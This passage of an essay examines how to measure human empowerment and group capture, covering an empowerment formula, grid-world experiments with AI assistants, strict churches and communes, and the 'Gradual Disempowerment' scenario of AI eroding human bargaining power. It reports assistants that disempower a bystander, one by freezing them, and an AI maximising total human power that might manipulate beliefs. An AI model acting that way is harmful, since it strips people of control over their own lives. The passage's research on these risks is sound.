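log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + …)

where ζ is a number that determines how much extra weight goes to goals she can achieve reliably. Take ζ = 2, and suppose that before joining she had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four goals: becoming a doctor, staying close to her family, holding an ordinary job and handing out leaflets. Her power was log₂(4 × 0.81) ≈ 1.70. After ten years in the cult, with no savings and no contact with her parents, her chances might be 10%, 30%, 20% and 100%. Her power is now log₂(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 1) ≈ 0.19. The pianist may be just as single-minded, but if she could still succeed at most other things, her power has hardly fallen.

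This is the most promising of the standards, because it distinguishes the recruit from the pianist without relying on whether either approves of her life. But someone has to choose the list of goals, and the measure can't detect a cult that changes only what people want. It can also rate a captured member as more powerful, because one of the axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is that power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. If the recruit has an even chance of success at medicine and at leaflets, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the cult then guarantees her success at leaflets and makes medicine impossible, the sum rises to 1, so her measured power increases. With ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow, the two situations score the same.

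### Helping one person at another's expense

Measuring empowerment is harder in a group because one person's options depend on what others do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a simulated grid of 25 squares. The user and the bystander each try to reach changing goals, and boxes may block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, each with different abilities.

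Depending on the kind of assistant, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it tried to infer the user's goal and help with that. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there.

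They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, testing it on 106 layouts in which the bystander had previously lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These are tiny artificial worlds, and the bystander never adapted to the assistant. Still, the experiment clearly shows that someone can lose control over their surroundings without anyone intending it.

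Adding up members' power can also hide capture. If a leader gains 3 bits of empowerment and two followers lose 1 bit each, the total still rises by 1 bit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) acknowledges that an AI system maximising aggregate human power might redistribute power between people and manipulate their beliefs. It leaves open whether this would be undesirable, since it would happen only when total power increased. To detect capture, one should therefore measure each member's power separately, as well as the group's.

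### Strict churches and long-lived communes

Many religious groups forbid things that seem harmless, such as coffee or ordinary clothes. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people could benefit from such rules, although critics often attribute members' obedience to indoctrination. The paper treats a religion as a club whose members get more out of it when others take part.

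Suppose a congregation has five members, each with one free evening a week. Each member who spends it at the congregation gives 1 unit of utility to every member, including themselves. A member who goes out instead gets 2 units, and the others get nothing from it. If all five attend, each gets 5. But a member who skips while the others attend gets 4 from their attendance and 2 from the evening out, for a total of 6. Everyone therefore goes out, and each gets only 2.

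Now suppose the congregation requires its members to wear strange clothes. Outsiders avoid them, which cuts the value of an evening out to a quarter of what it was, or 0.5. Attending is now the better choice, and everyone gets 5. The clothes also keep out people who would take without giving. Someone whose evenings out are worth 8 could have joined the relaxed congregation, skipped every meeting and got 4 + 8 = 12. In the strict one she could get at most 4 + 2 = 6, which is less than the 8 she gets by staying out, so she doesn't join.

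Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, where ideology could play no part. Participants divided money between a group fund and a private account, and some chose to join groups that reduced the return on private accounts. The sacrifice made individuals better off. This is good evidence that a group can have strange rules without having captured its members.

But the same rules can make capture easier. Suppose outsiders keep avoiding people who have left the strict congregation. A member who leaves then gets 0.5, so a leader could take almost 4.5 of the member's 5 units before she would be better off leaving. Without the stigma, she would get 2 after leaving, and the leader could take only 3. Competition between congregations may protect new recruits, but it does little for members whom nobody else will accept.

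*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) offers a larger test, using data on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. It tests the theory that burdensome rules help members trust one another, because only committed people will put up with them. Sosis and Bressler counted each commune's burdensome rules, such as bans on alcohol or jewellery and limits on contact with outsiders, and compared the count with how long the commune lasted.

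Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones, and the more demanding religious communes lasted longer. Among secular communes, however, those with stricter rules didn't last longer. If sacrifice worked only by discouraging free riders, we would expect the same pattern in both. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules.

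In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival once they controlled for other factors. A commune's population, age and land ownership did make a difference. This is consistent with the earlier result about requirements, but it is a reason not to credit religion itself with keeping communes alive.

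None of this measures how well the members lived. If people could leave, a commune that lasted fifty years must have offered enough of them something better than their alternatives. It may also have made those alternatives worse, as the Hutterite colony's property rules did. A commune that broke up after three years may have failed its members, or they may have learned a trade there and left for better lives.

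A survey of current members can't show whether membership benefits people or captures them, because it misses those who left. If 100 people join, 70 leave unhappy and 30 stay, the survey could find that everyone approves. Researchers would need to follow everyone who joined and compare them with similar people who never joined.

### Groups that need their members

Kulveit's argument that groups treat people well because they need people depends on bargaining power, not on what the groups want. Suppose a firm earns 100 and would earn only 20 if its workers walked out. It would pay them up to 80 to stay. If machines took over most of the work and a walkout would only cut earnings to 80, the firm would pay at most 20. It still earns 100 and wants the same things, but its workers can demand much less.

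Kulveit's comparison with states that live on oil or diamonds rests on the same reasoning. Filan offers Norway and Australia as counterexamples, and Kulveit replies that good institutions may have come before the wealth. Norway fits this reply, because it had parliamentary government in the 1880s and found its large oil fields in 1969. Australia fits less well. The gold rush in the colony of Victoria began in 1851, before the colony had self-government, and all men gained the vote for its lower house only in 1857. But gold mining then required tens of thousands of miners, who could resist the government. In 1854, some took up arms at Ballarat over mining licences and their lack of a vote. Victoria may therefore support Kulveit's underlying argument better than the reply about institutions, because its wealth still depended on large numbers of people.

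The statistical evidence is mixed. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy in data on 113 countries. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that rising income from natural resources didn't generally make them more authoritarian. The argument from bargaining power is plausible, but resource-rich states are only weak evidence for it.

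Kulveit and five co-authors apply the argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Firms replace employees with AI systems where this is cheaper, and firms that don't are at a disadvantage against competitors. As wages fall, workers can no longer use the threat of a strike as leverage, and states rely less on taxing them. States may also need fewer officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because firms that no longer need people can use their wealth to influence laws and culture. The paper argues that this process could end in an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI system or a sudden technical leap.

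This kind of capture could happen without any change in what people want. Measuring current approval might reveal it, since people may well notice and object, but their objections would have less and less effect. Measuring what people can achieve is a better way to detect it early.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, focusing on their mechanisms. The step from being unnecessary to being powerless, for example, needs a mechanism. Most pensioners do no paid work, but they vote, own property and receive a large share of public spending in many rich countries. If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners and the law, people could similarly live on dividends and tax-funded payments even if nobody needed their labour.

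This objection is serious because it means that losing economic usefulness isn't enough by itself to make people lose their rights. The best reply is that pensioners' rights also depend on people who are still needed. Officials pay the pensions, and soldiers and police accept the results of elections. Most of these people have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems did those jobs too, pensioners' rights would depend on whose orders the systems followed.
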